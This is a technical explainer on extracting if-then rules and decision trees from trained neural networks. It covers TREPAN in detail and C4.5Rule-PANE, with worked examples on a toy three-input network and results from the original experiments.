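# Four classic algorithms for extracting rules from neural networks: TREPAN, C4.5Rule-PANE, REFNE and RxREN, and their use as baselines

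## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction produces if-then rules, or a decision tree, that describe how a trained model classifies its inputs. The model is usually a neural network, which passes a row of values, such as a patient's age, sex and cholesterol level, through layers of weighted sums to arrive at a class, such as "disease" or "healthy". An extracted rule might be "if cholesterol is above 200 and age is above 60, then disease". Each condition in the "if" part is called an antecedent. A set of rules often ends with a default rule, which gives a class to any input that no other rule covers.

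Work on rule extraction began in the late 1980s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 distinct methods for feed-forward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. All but three give global explanations, which describe the network's behaviour over all inputs rather than a single prediction.

Four older algorithms still matter because researchers use them as baselines for judging new methods. Craven and Shavlik presented the oldest, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It produces a decision tree. C4.5Rule-PANE and REFNE, the latter by Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003), produce rules and were designed for ensembles, in which several networks are trained on different samples of the data and a vote decides the class. RxREN, from 2012, produces rules that give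 a range of values for each input. Nearly everything known about the four comes from classifiers for tabular data, most of them small networks.

### Why the weights explain so little

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total s through a fixed function. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the network can print out every weight.

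*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains why a printout of the network's weights does not help much. A typical network of that time already had hundreds or thousands of weights. Hidden units between the input and output combine several inputs, so the effect of cholesterol on the answer can depend on age, and can rise over one range and fall over another. The hidden units usually don't match anything a doctor would have a word for. The network tends to spread one meaningful feature over many hidden units, and each hidden unit plays a part in several features.

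A short list of rules is meant to explain a network's behavior in a way that its weights do not. Craven mentions a doctor who wants to check how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before relying on it, and a scientist who hopes to find a pattern in the model that nobody had noticed in the data. Craven's reason for extracting rules from a network, rather than training a decision tree directly on the data, is that networks predict better than trees on some problems. The case for rule extraction is a good deal weaker on problems where they do not.

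For a network with yes/no inputs, an exact set of rules always exists because the number of possible combinations of inputs is finite, but a short set can be hard to find. Each input can appear in a rule as "yes", appear as "no" or be absent, so n inputs allow 3^n possible "if" parts, or 27 for three inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) notes that extracting rules is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Practical algorithms therefore return rules that only approximate the network and have errors of their own.

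### The example network

A toy network makes the algorithms easier to compare. It has three yes/no inputs, a, b and c, and outputs yes when at least two of them are yes. It outputs yes for four of the eight possible input combinations.

| a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
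| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

The table does not include the network's weights. Many different networks, with one hidden unit or fifty, would produce the same eight rows, and the four algorithms would treat them all as the same network.

### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted existing methods into three families by how much each method uses the network's internal structure. Most later surveys have kept these families.

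Decompositional methods use the network's weights to find rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then chain these into rules that run from the inputs to the output. Craven works through the simplest case, a single unit with five yes/no inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and whose bias is −9. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, and the unit's output is yes when the total is above zero. If the first two inputs are yes and the fifth is no, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the third and fourth inputs are, so this combination makes a valid rule. The rule needs the condition on the fifth input because the total could otherwise drop to −3. Two more rules of the same kind cover the remaining cases where the output is yes. In a network with hidden layers, the same arithmetic works only if every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off, and Craven points out that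 this is often false in trained networks.

Pedagogical methods do not use the network's weights. They extract rules that connect its inputs directly to the classes it returns. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing the approach in 1994, and Andrews and colleagues with naming it. Because these methods don't depend on the model's internals, they work just as well on ensembles and other kinds of classifiers, so more recent literature calls them model-agnostic.

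Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by using some knowledge of the network's interior to produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. DEDEC, for instance, analyses the weights to select which inputs to include in the rules.

The boundaries between the families are slightly vague. VIA, an algorithm from the mid-1990s, checks a candidate rule by calculating the range of values each layer of the network could take if the rule's conditions held. Zhou lists it as pedagogical. El Mekkaoui and colleagues later listed it as eclectic, which is correct if "pedagogical" means never using the weights.

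By that same test, all four algorithms are pedagogical. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, chose them for a comparison partly because none of them considers the network's weights or structure. RxREN does remove input neurons one at a time, discarding those whose removal lowers accuracy by at most 1%, but this requires no access to the weights. An input neuron only passes a value on, so removing it has the same effect as feeding in a zero in its place. Vilone and Longo liken this step to feature selection, which means choosing the columns of a table that a model needs, and they judge that it carries over easily to other kinds of model.

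### Query, relabel, generate, fit

TREPAN, C4.5Rule-PANE and REFNE all relabel the network's training data. They query the network with each training example to see which class it assigns, then replace the example's true class with that one. If the training data for the example network contained a patient with a and b but not c, and the hospital had recorded "no", the relabelled data would show "yes", because that is the network's output for this input. The label changes even though the hospital may well have been right, because the rules are supposed to describe the network.

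Next, the algorithm generates new inputs and queries the network on those too. The network can label any number of them with almost no effort, whereas a person learning from ordinary data is limited to existing examples and may need a medical test or a year of waiting to get another. REFNE picks a random value for each input from across its range, and according to Vilone and Longo, its designers considered it enough to double the size of the training set. TREPAN generates inputs while building its tree, wherever it has too few examples to choose the next test.

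The last step is to fit a readable model to the enlarged, relabelled data. TREPAN fits a tree, while C4.5Rule-PANE and REFNE each fit a set of rules. RxREN follows this procedure only loosely. It also learns from the network's outputs, but instead of generating new examples, it removes input features from existing ones.

Generated inputs can change the result. Suppose that b and c always have the same value in the example network's training data. The network's output then equals b, so the single rule "if b then yes", with "no" as the default, matches it perfectly on this data. So does "if c then yes". But the network depends on all three inputs, so neither rule describes it. When the algorithm generates inputs on which b and c differ, the rule based on b fails on half of them.

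*CGXplain* (2023) points out that, in rule extraction generally, the extracted model is not guaranteed to rely on the same variables as the network when inputs are correlated. Random inputs help by breaking up the correlations, but they also include combinations that never occur in reality, and an algorithm can produce rules for those.

### Fidelity, accuracy and two other criteria

Two different questions arise about any extracted rule set: whether it matches the network, and whether it is right. The usual measures are fidelity for the match and accuracy for being right. Zhou defines them over a set of test inputs x. Write R(x) for the class that the rules give, N(x) for the class that the network gives and h(x) for the true class. Then

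fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree, and accuracy is the share on which the rules give the true class. Vilone and Longo use the same two ratios but call accuracy "correctness".

Over all eight inputs, the rule "if b then yes, otherwise no" disagrees with the example network on two, the one where only b is yes and the one where only b is no, so its fidelity is 6/8, or 75%. Now suppose the network is wrong about the input where only b is yes, and the true class there is yes. The network is then accurate on seven of the eight inputs. The rule is also accurate on seven, because it is right about that input and wrong only about the one where only b is no. Its accuracy is therefore 87.5%, while its fidelity is still 75%. Raising either accuracy or fidelity can lower the other, a conflict that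 Zhou and colleagues encountered with REFNE.

Fidelity and accuracy are two of the four criteria that Andrews and colleagues proposed. The third, consistency, holds when rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test inputs in the same way. The fourth is comprehensibility, which researchers measure by counting the rules and the antecedents in each rule. This count is easy to make and compare, but it only approximates comprehensibility, since ten short rules about obscure laboratory values may mean less to a reader than twenty about age and weight. Later comparisons have added to the list, and Vilone and Longo use eight metrics.

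### Decision trees and information gain

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. The input starts at the top node, the root, where a test such as "is a yes?" determines which branch it follows. Each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. Every path from the root to a leaf can be read as a rule whose antecedents are the outcomes of the tests along the way.

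A tree-learning program builds the tree from the top down. At each node it has some set S of examples and must choose a test that separates the classes well. The standard yardstick is entropy, the average amount of information, in bits, that it takes to identify the class of an example drawn from S. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the classes in S, then

info(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

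Entropy is zero when all the examples belong to one class, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally common. A test T divides S into subsets S₁, S₂ and so on. The entropy that remains is the average over the subsets, weighted by their size, and the information gain is the difference:

gain(T) = info(S) − (|S₁|/|S| · info(S₁) + |S₂|/|S| · info(S₂) + …)

For the example network, S is the whole table, with four yes outputs and four no outputs, so info(S) is 1 bit. A test on a splits the table in half. Where a is yes, three outputs are yes and one is no, so the entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.811 bits. Where a is no, the proportions are reversed and the entropy is again 0.811 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

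Information gain has a known weakness for tests with many outcomes. Give each of the eight rows a serial number and test that: every subset contains one row, no entropy remains, and the gain is a full bit, although a serial number is useless for classifying anything new. C4.5, the tree-learning program on which C4.5Rule-PANE builds, therefore uses the gain ratio by default. It divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself:

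gain ratio(T) = gain(T) / −(|S₁|/|S| · log₂(|S₁|/|S|) + |S₂|/|S| · log₂(|S₂|/|S|) + …)

Testing *a* splits the rows into two equal halves, so the divisor is 1 and the ratio stays at 0.189. Testing the serial number splits them into eight subsets, so the divisor is 3 and the ratio is 0.333. The serial number is a useless test, but it still has the higher ratio because the table is so small. With eight copies of each row, numbered from 1 to 64, the serial number's divisor rises to 6 and its ratio falls to 0.167, which is lower than the ratio for *a*.

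The inputs b and c score the same as a because all three have identical roles in the network. More than four fifths of the uncertainty about the output remains after the first test, whichever of the three the program puts at the root.

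## TREPAN: a decision tree grown by querying the network

An ordinary tree program would follow that first test with tests on b and c and would need five internal nodes (nodes that hold a test) to reproduce the example network. TREPAN needs only one, because each of its tests can combine several inputs, here a, b and c. It can search for such tests at any depth of the tree because the network labels as many examples as the search requires.

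Craven and Shavlik described the algorithm in a short conference paper. Craven changed several details in his 1996 thesis but kept the name, so two researchers who use "TREPAN" as a baseline may be running slightly different programs.

Both versions of TREPAN follow the same outline. TREPAN relabels the training data with the network's classes, starts with a tree that is a single leaf, and puts that leaf in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the leaf at the head of the queue, picks a test for it, gives it a child for each of the two outcomes, and queues any child that can't stay a leaf. With each queued leaf, it stores the training examples that reach the leaf and the test outcomes that lead there from the root. Craven and Shavlik call these outcomes constraints, because every input that TREPAN generates for the leaf has to satisfy them.

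### Generating inputs for one node

Decision-tree algorithms have fewer examples to work with at each successive level of the tree. One dataset in the original experiment describes 303 heart patients, so after four even splits a node holds fewer than 20 of them. C4.5 would choose its next test using only those patients. TREPAN has a parameter for the minimum number of examples, which Craven and Shavlik set to 1,000, so it would generate more than 980 additional inputs and query the network for their classes.

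To generate an input, TREPAN draws a value for each feature (each column of the data) according to how often the values occur in the training data. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their frequencies. For a number such as age, it uses a smooth curve built by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every value in the data and averages them. TREPAN can easily satisfy an ordinary constraint. If the path to the node includes "age above 60", it draws the age from the part of the curve above 60.

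An m-of-n test on the path is harder to handle because an input can pass it in several ways. The procedure in Craven's thesis picks one of the listed conditions at random, favouring the likelier ones, makes it true, and repeats this until enough conditions hold. It then draws everything else freely. Suppose the test is 2-of-{a,b,c}, and a, b and c are each "yes" in half of the training data. The procedure sets two of them to yes and draws the third at random, so all three are yes in half of the generated inputs. If the program instead drew inputs at random and discarded those that failed the test, all three would be yes in a quarter of them. Craven describes the result as the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, which is not quite right, since inputs that meet more than m conditions come up too often. This doesn't affect the example network, because all four inputs that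 pass have the same class.

Two m-of-n tests are even harder to satisfy together if they share a feature, and finding an input that satisfies a set of such tests is NP-hard in general. TREPAN avoids this problem by using each feature in at most one m-of-n test on any path.

Because the program draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in real data. In the thesis, it partly corrects for this by re-estimating the frequencies at a node from the training examples that reach it, if a statistical test finds that the new frequencies differ from those higher up the tree. When Craven removed this refinement, fidelity on six datasets hardly changed.

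The queries themselves mattered more. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on three of the six datasets and about the same on two. On the sixth, records of telephone-line faults, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features in those records depend on one another, and Craven attributes the rise to the generated inputs, which did not reflect these dependencies and so misled the program. Craven also tried drawing all values with equal probability, regardless of their frequency in the data. This lowered fidelity considerably on three datasets, most of all on the telephone records.

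### Choosing which leaf to expand

C4.5 grows its tree branch by branch and stops only when every branch is finished, so the order of the work has no effect on the tree. TREPAN usually stops earlier, at a size limit, and the order then decides which parts of the network the tree describes in detail. The program gives each queued leaf n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that reach the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs for which the leaf's class matches the network's. TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest score first, which is called best-first expansion.

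Suppose leaf P receives 60% of all inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them, while leaf Q receives 10% and agrees on 60% of those.

f(P) = 0.60 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.030

f(Q) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.040

TREPAN expands Q, although six times as many inputs reach P. A leaf's score is the share of all inputs that reach it and are classified differently by the tree and the network, so the scores of all leaves add up to one minus the tree's fidelity. If the tree agrees with the network on the other 30% of inputs, its fidelity is 93%, and a perfect subtree under Q would raise it to 97%.

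That 97% is an upper limit, however, because the score measures the room for improvement at a leaf but not whether any test can achieve it. If no test can separate the classes at Q, TREPAN still expands Q first and uses up one of its nodes.

Craven compared best-first expansion with a version that adds a whole level of the tree at a time, and the two reached nearly the same fidelity on all six datasets. The benefit of best-first expansion is mostly convenience, since a user can ask for a tree with nine or ten internal nodes, whereas complete levels allow only 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

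### Searching for an m-of-n test

An m-of-n test lists n conditions, and an input passes when at least m of them hold. The test 1-of-{a,b} means "a or b", and 2-of-{a,b} means "a and b". Murphy and Pazzani introduced such tests to decision trees in 1991 with a program called ID2-of-3, and Craven and Shavlik adopted its search method for TREPAN.

The search starts with the single-feature test that has the highest gain ratio. For a feature with several values, the candidates are tests such as "colour is red", and for a numeric feature they are thresholds such as "age above 60". TREPAN then tries to improve this test by adding conditions. Each time it adds one, it can leave m unchanged, which makes the test easier to pass, or raise m by one, which makes it harder. It keeps whichever change gives the highest gain ratio and stops when no change helps.

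A small table can show the whole search on the example network. We assume that the eight possible inputs occur equally often in TREPAN's sample. Features a, b and c tie as the first test, so we assume TREPAN picks a.

| Test | Pass: outputs yes / no | Fail: outputs yes / no | Gain (bits) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 1-of-{a,b} | 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0.311 | 0.384 |
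| 2-of-{a,b} | 2 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0.311 | 0.384 |
| 1-of-{a,b,c} | 4 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| 2-of-{a,b,c} | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-{a,b,c} | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.138 | 0.254 |

For 1-of-{a,b}, six inputs pass, and their entropy is 0.918 bits because four have output yes and two have output no. The two inputs that fail both have output no, so their entropy is 0. The remaining entropy is 6/8 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the gain is 0.311. The 6/2 split has an entropy of 0.811, so the gain ratio is 0.311/0.811 = 0.384. The numbers for 2-of-{a,b} are the same, with yes and no exchanged.

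The program can break this tie either way, because both tests lead to 2-of-{a,b,c}. It either adds c to 1-of-{a,b} and raises m to 2, or adds c to 2-of-{a,b} and leaves m unchanged. The gain ratio has risen from 0.189 to 0.384 to 1, and a single node now reproduces the network.

The example suits the method unusually well, because the network computes an m-of-n function and every step towards that function raises the score. In general, this kind of search can stop at a test that no single addition improves, even though a better test exists.

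Craven's thesis replaces the gain ratio in the search with plain information gain, on the grounds that every test has only two outcomes, so the bias towards many-valued tests cannot arise. On the example network the search takes the same route, with gains of 0.189, 0.311 and 1. The thesis version also keeps the two best tests at each step instead of one. Craven argues that a search with one candidate has to start from either a feature or its negation, and a wrong choice could put the best test out of reach. The thesis gives the example of a search for 2-of-{not a, not b, not c} that starts from a.

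The illustration fails because that search can arrive at 2-of-{a,b,c}. Every input passes exactly one of these two tests, so both divide the inputs into the same two groups, and a tree can use either. Any m-of-n test on yes/no features has a counterpart of this kind with all the conditions negated. Keeping two candidates might help for other reasons, but Craven found no clear benefit when he tested this in an improved version of ID2-of-3. Keeping only one gave slightly lower accuracy on five datasets, though none of those differences was significant, and significantly higher accuracy on the telephone records.

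Two further changes are meant to keep tests short. The program rejects a new condition unless it significantly changes how the examples are divided, and at the end it deletes any condition it can drop without losing information gain. Tests can still become very long. The thesis prints a tree with two internal nodes for recognising protein-coding DNA. One node tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word. The other tests for at least 14 of 28.

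TREPAN reached higher fidelity with m-of-n tests than with single-feature tests on most of Craven's datasets, for the same number of nodes. On one dataset, a one-node tree did better than far larger trees with ordinary tests. Craven acknowledges that counting nodes makes the m-of-n trees look simpler than they are, since a node with 28 conditions counts the same as a node with one, and such a test is long when written out as plain rules.

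The search also takes time. Craven's upper bound on the time to expand a node is proportional to s²p³v², where s is the number of examples, p the number of features and v the largest number of values any feature has. Doubling the number of features can therefore multiply the time by eight. The bound grows much more slowly than the number of possible "if" parts, which grows as 3^p, but it is still large when there are thousands of features. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) names the m-of-n tests as an obstacle to using TREPAN on high-dimensional problems.

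### When to stop

A new child stays a leaf if the network gives nearly all the inputs that reach it the same class. TREPAN cannot try every input, so it queries the network until it has enough evidence. If p is the true share of the commonest class at the node, the rule requires

prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ

Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so the program must establish with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at the node belong to one class.

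It is easy to work out how many answers this takes when they all agree. If the commonest class had a share of exactly 0.95, the probability of N identical answers in a row would be 0.95^N. The rule needs that probability to fall below 0.05:

0.95^N < 0.05, so N > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The node therefore needs 59 unanimous answers. Craven's thesis uses the approximation z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is 1.645 for a δ of 0.05. This gives 51.4, which rounds up to 52 answers. The approximation is a little lax, since a node with a share of exactly 0.95 would produce 52 identical answers about 6.9% of the time.

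The example network outputs yes for every input that passes 2-of-{a,b,c} and no for every input that fails. After 59 answers on each side, TREPAN turns both children into leaves. The queue is then empty, so the tree is finished.

Real networks rarely divide up so neatly, so the size limit usually ends the process. The user sets the maximum number of internal nodes, and TREPAN stops there even if leaves remain in the queue. The confidence rule doesn't cover those leaves, so it gives no guarantee for the tree as a whole. The thesis version sets aside a tenth of the training data, measures the tree's fidelity on those examples after each expansion, and returns the tree that scored highest. It also replaces any subtree whose leaves all have the same class with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

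### The original experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class datasets. One contains the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, and the task is to predict each member's party. They removed the votes on freezing physicians' fees to make this harder. Another holds the records of the 303 heart patients. The other two contain stretches of DNA. One has 468 stretches and is used for recognising promoters, which mark where a cell starts to copy a gene. The other has 20,000 and is used for recognising regions that encode proteins.

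The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test, and its trees could have at most 15 internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik also trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 directly on the data, with the true classes. They used cross-validation, splitting the data into parts (ten for most datasets, four for protein coding) and testing on each part in turn after training on the others.

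| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of the other two programs on every dataset. The lead was statistically significant on all but promoters, where TREPAN beat C4.5 by 3.2 points, or about 15 examples. The voting result also looks fragile, since the lead over C4.5 was only 1.6 points, or about seven members of Congress. When Craven repeated the comparison for the thesis, the lead was again 1.6 points but was no longer significant. Only the lead on heart disease was large, at almost 11 points.

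Craven explains in the thesis that he chose the datasets because networks predict better than trees on them, so they are not a random sample of problems. The accuracy figures therefore support only the claim that when a network has found something C4.5 misses, a tree extracted from the network can keep part of its advantage.

Fidelity is the more relevant measure for an explanation, but on the promoter problem the tree matched the true classes (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). Because there are only two classes, one of them must be right whenever the tree and the network disagree. They disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the network was 3 points more accurate overall, so the network was right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree on about 5.7%. The tree therefore gave the correct class for roughly 60% of the network's errors, which made up 9.4% of the examples,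 so it is a poor guide to why the network goes wrong. For heart disease, the figure is about 10%, so that tree reproduced about 90% of the network's errors.

Craven and Shavlik measured tree size both by the number of internal nodes and by the total number of conditions in the tests.

| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
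| ID2-of-3 nodes | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| TREPAN nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5 conditions | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| ID2-of-3 conditions | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| TREPAN conditions | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees have the fewest nodes in every case, but it was the only one of the three methods limited to 15 nodes. Measured by number of conditions, its trees are about the same size as C4.5's on heart disease and voting, twice as large on promoters and less than a quarter of the size on protein coding. Craven and Shavlik conclude that the extracted trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones. This assumes that a condition in an m-of-n test is as easy to read as a separate test, which they did not check with readers.

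The thesis repeats the experiment with higher settings, at least 10,000 examples per test and up to 31 internal nodes, and adds two datasets. One is the telephone records, for which TREPAN described ensembles of 20 networks, and the other is NETtalk, which involves predicting which syllables of English words carry the stress. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on voting. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both other tree programs on three of the six datasets, but the improved ID2-of-3 was significantly more accurate than TREPAN on NETtalk. The promoter trees averaged 105.5 conditions, against 7.0 for C4.5. They matched the network somewhat better than the conference paper's trees, but few people would find them easy to read.

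The heart-disease tree printed in the thesis gives a better idea of what a user would see. It has seven internal nodes. The root is a 4-of-10 test, which classes the patient as healthy if at least four of ten findings are present. Otherwise, the next node checks the result of an exercise test, and an abnormal result leads straight to "disease". Most of the ten findings are unsurprising signs of health, such as a normal resting electrocardiogram and no chest pain during exercise. But a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl also counts towards health, although doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor. The tree alone isn't enough to tell whether the network works this way or the search picked up the condition by accident. Anyone with access to the network could find out by changing the blood sugar in a few hundred records and querying the network again.

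Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained. One predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five internal nodes agreed with the network on only about 80% of days about whether the rate would rise or fall, but trading on the tree's predictions would have produced nearly the same profits and losses as trading on the network's. The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as this network about 90% of the time, and most of the disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, even those where the network barely preferred one option, so a figure of 80% or 90% can understate how much of the network's behaviour a tree has captured.

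### Later variants

Craven and Shavlik released the software online, and other researchers have since changed nearly every part of the algorithm. Craven had already written two simpler versions, one with only single-feature tests and one with "or" tests in place of m-of-n tests.

ExTree, which Dancey, McLean and Bandar published in 2004, generates inputs the way TREPAN does but fits the tree with CART, a standard program that tests one feature at each node. This avoids the long m-of-n tests but requires more nodes wherever the network combines several features. *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007) replaced the class at each leaf with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and compared the result with C4.5 and ExTree on 12 datasets. Such a leaf can follow the network more closely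 than a fixed class can, but it brings back some of the weights that rule extraction was supposed to remove.

*Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks* (Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, 1999) describes FuzzyTrepan, which uses fuzzy decision trees, where an input can satisfy a condition to a degree. For example, a 59-year-old patient might count as mostly "old", whereas an ordinary threshold at 60 would classify the patient as not old. FuzzyTrepan also adds heuristics for generating artificial inputs.

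Karim and Zhou (2015) extended the algorithm in *X-TREPAN* to networks that predict a number, such as body-fat percentage. In their published results, they divided the numbers into bands, from "toned" to "obese", and reported how often the tree gave the right band. X-TREPAN got 96.8% right on the body-fat data and TREPAN 92.1%, a difference of three people out of 63. They reported accuracy but not fidelity, so it is hard to tell whether X-TREPAN describes the network any better than TREPAN does.

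*TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019) changes the choice of tests more radically. It favours features that stand for general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily. To judge how general a concept is, it uses an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field that records which are special cases of which. Each feature gets an information content between 0 and 1, higher for more specific concepts, and the program multiplies a test's information gain by one minus this number. In the paper's example about loans, "loan applicant" has an information content of 0.73, so a test on it keeps only 27% of its gain. A test on a feature missing from the ontology keeps none.

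In a user study with trees about loans and heart disease, people found these trees easier to understand than standard TREPAN's, and Confalonieri and colleagues report little loss of fidelity. However, the method is biased against obscure features, so it may leave one out of the explanation even if the network relies on it. Their account of TREPAN orders the queue by information gain, whereas the original uses reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

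*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces TREPAC, which addresses the missing guarantee for the tree as a whole. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses levels of fidelity and confidence, and a formula gives the number of examples the program must query before building the tree. Ozaki and colleagues applied TREPAC to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models, to study which occupations lead the models to fill a gap in a sentence with "he" or "she". The most common rule in the extracted trees linked "nurse" with "she".

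Ozaki and colleagues calculated that TREPAC needed between 124 and 546 examples to guarantee a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. Their sentence template has only 360 possible versions, so when the requirement exceeded 360, querying the model on every sentence would have taken fewer queries and measured the fidelity exactly. The guarantee is more useful when there are too many inputs to list. It also requires all the examples to come from one fixed distribution, so TREPAC cannot generate extra inputs for a particular node as TREPAN does. They leave combining the guarantee with this kind of sampling to future work.

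## C4.5Rule-PANE: rules learned from data relabelled by an ensemble

Unlike TREPAN, which queries the network while building its tree, C4.5Rule-PANE makes all its queries first and then passes the labelled data to a standard rule learner. This learner is C4.5 Rule, the part of Ross Quinlan's C4.5 software that turns a decision tree into if-then rules. "PANE" stands for "preceded by artificial neural ensemble". Zhou and Jiang (2003), in *Medical diagnosis with C4.5 rule preceded by artificial neural network ensemble*, designed the method for doctors, who need both accurate diagnoses and the reasons for them.

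### Relabelling by majority vote

C4.5Rule-PANE builds its ensemble by bagging. Each network trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random from the training set with replacement and has the same size. Some patients therefore appear several times in a sample and others not at all. In a training set of l patients, the chance that a sample misses a given patient is (1 − 1/l)^l, or about 37% unless l is very small.

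Voting works best when the networks make different mistakes. If 11 networks each misclassified 20% of patients in a two-class problem, and their mistakes were independent, the majority vote would misclassify only 1.2% of patients. Real ensembles gain much less, because networks trained on overlapping samples share many of their mistakes.

The program relabels all l training patients with the ensemble's answers. Zhou and Jiang expected a rule learner to do better with the new labels than the old ones, since a vote can smooth out errors in the records. The program can also generate m random inputs and label them in the same way. The ratio µ = m/l is the number of random inputs for each real one. Onaci, Vidrighin and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, report in *Enhancing Classifiers through Neural Network Ensembles* that µ = 3 gave the lowest error in Zhou and Jiang's tests. With 300 patients,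 that means 900 random inputs, so three quarters of the rule learner's examples are artificial.

### From six paths to three rules

C4.5 Rule starts by growing an ordinary decision tree. On the eight rows of the example network, a, b and c tie for the first test, so suppose the program tests a first and then b on both branches. Wherever a and b differ, it also has to test c. The tree has six leaves, two reached after two tests and four after three, so the average path length is (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/6 = 2.67.

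Each path becomes a rule, and the program tries to shorten it by dropping antecedents. To decide whether a shorter rule is better, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the error rate, which is the highest rate at which there would still be a 25% chance of seeing so few errors. For a rule that covers N examples and makes no errors, this is

estimate = 1 − 0.25^(1/N)

The path "a, not b, c" covers one row, so its error estimate is 0.75. Dropping "not b" leaves "a and c", which covers two rows without error and has an estimate of 0.5. Dropping either of the other antecedents lets in a row with the wrong class and raises the estimate to 0.87. The program therefore drops "not b". It then stops, because dropping "c" as well would leave "a", which covers four rows with one error, and would raise the estimate to 0.54.

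| Path in the tree | Class | Antecedents that remain |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | a, b |
| a, not b, c | yes | a, c |
| a, not b, not c | no | not b, not c |
| not a, b, c | yes | b, c |
| not a, b, not c | no | not a, not c |
| not a, not b | no | not a, not b |

The last step removes rules that don't help and adds a default rule. With "no" as the default, the three rules for "no" make no difference to any prediction, so they can go. What remains is

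- if a and b, then yes
- if a and c, then yes
- if b and c, then yes
- otherwise no.

This list classifies all eight inputs as the network does. It has six antecedents, compared with three conditions in TREPAN's single test, but readers don't need to know what an m-of-n test is to understand it. The three rules overlap when a, b and c are all yes, harmlessly here because they give the same class. The default rule covers the other half of the inputs, so a patient who receives a "no" learns only that none of the rules for "yes" applied.

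### Why the rules may overrule the ensemble

Zhou and Jiang used the ensemble to get rules that would diagnose new patients correctly. Zhou later defended putting accuracy first, arguing that people use neural networks because the networks predict well on some problems. For someone who wants an accurate and readable model, a rule that copies the network's mistakes is worse than one that corrects them. Someone who wants to know how the network works needs fidelity instead. REFNE can serve either purpose, depending on its settings.

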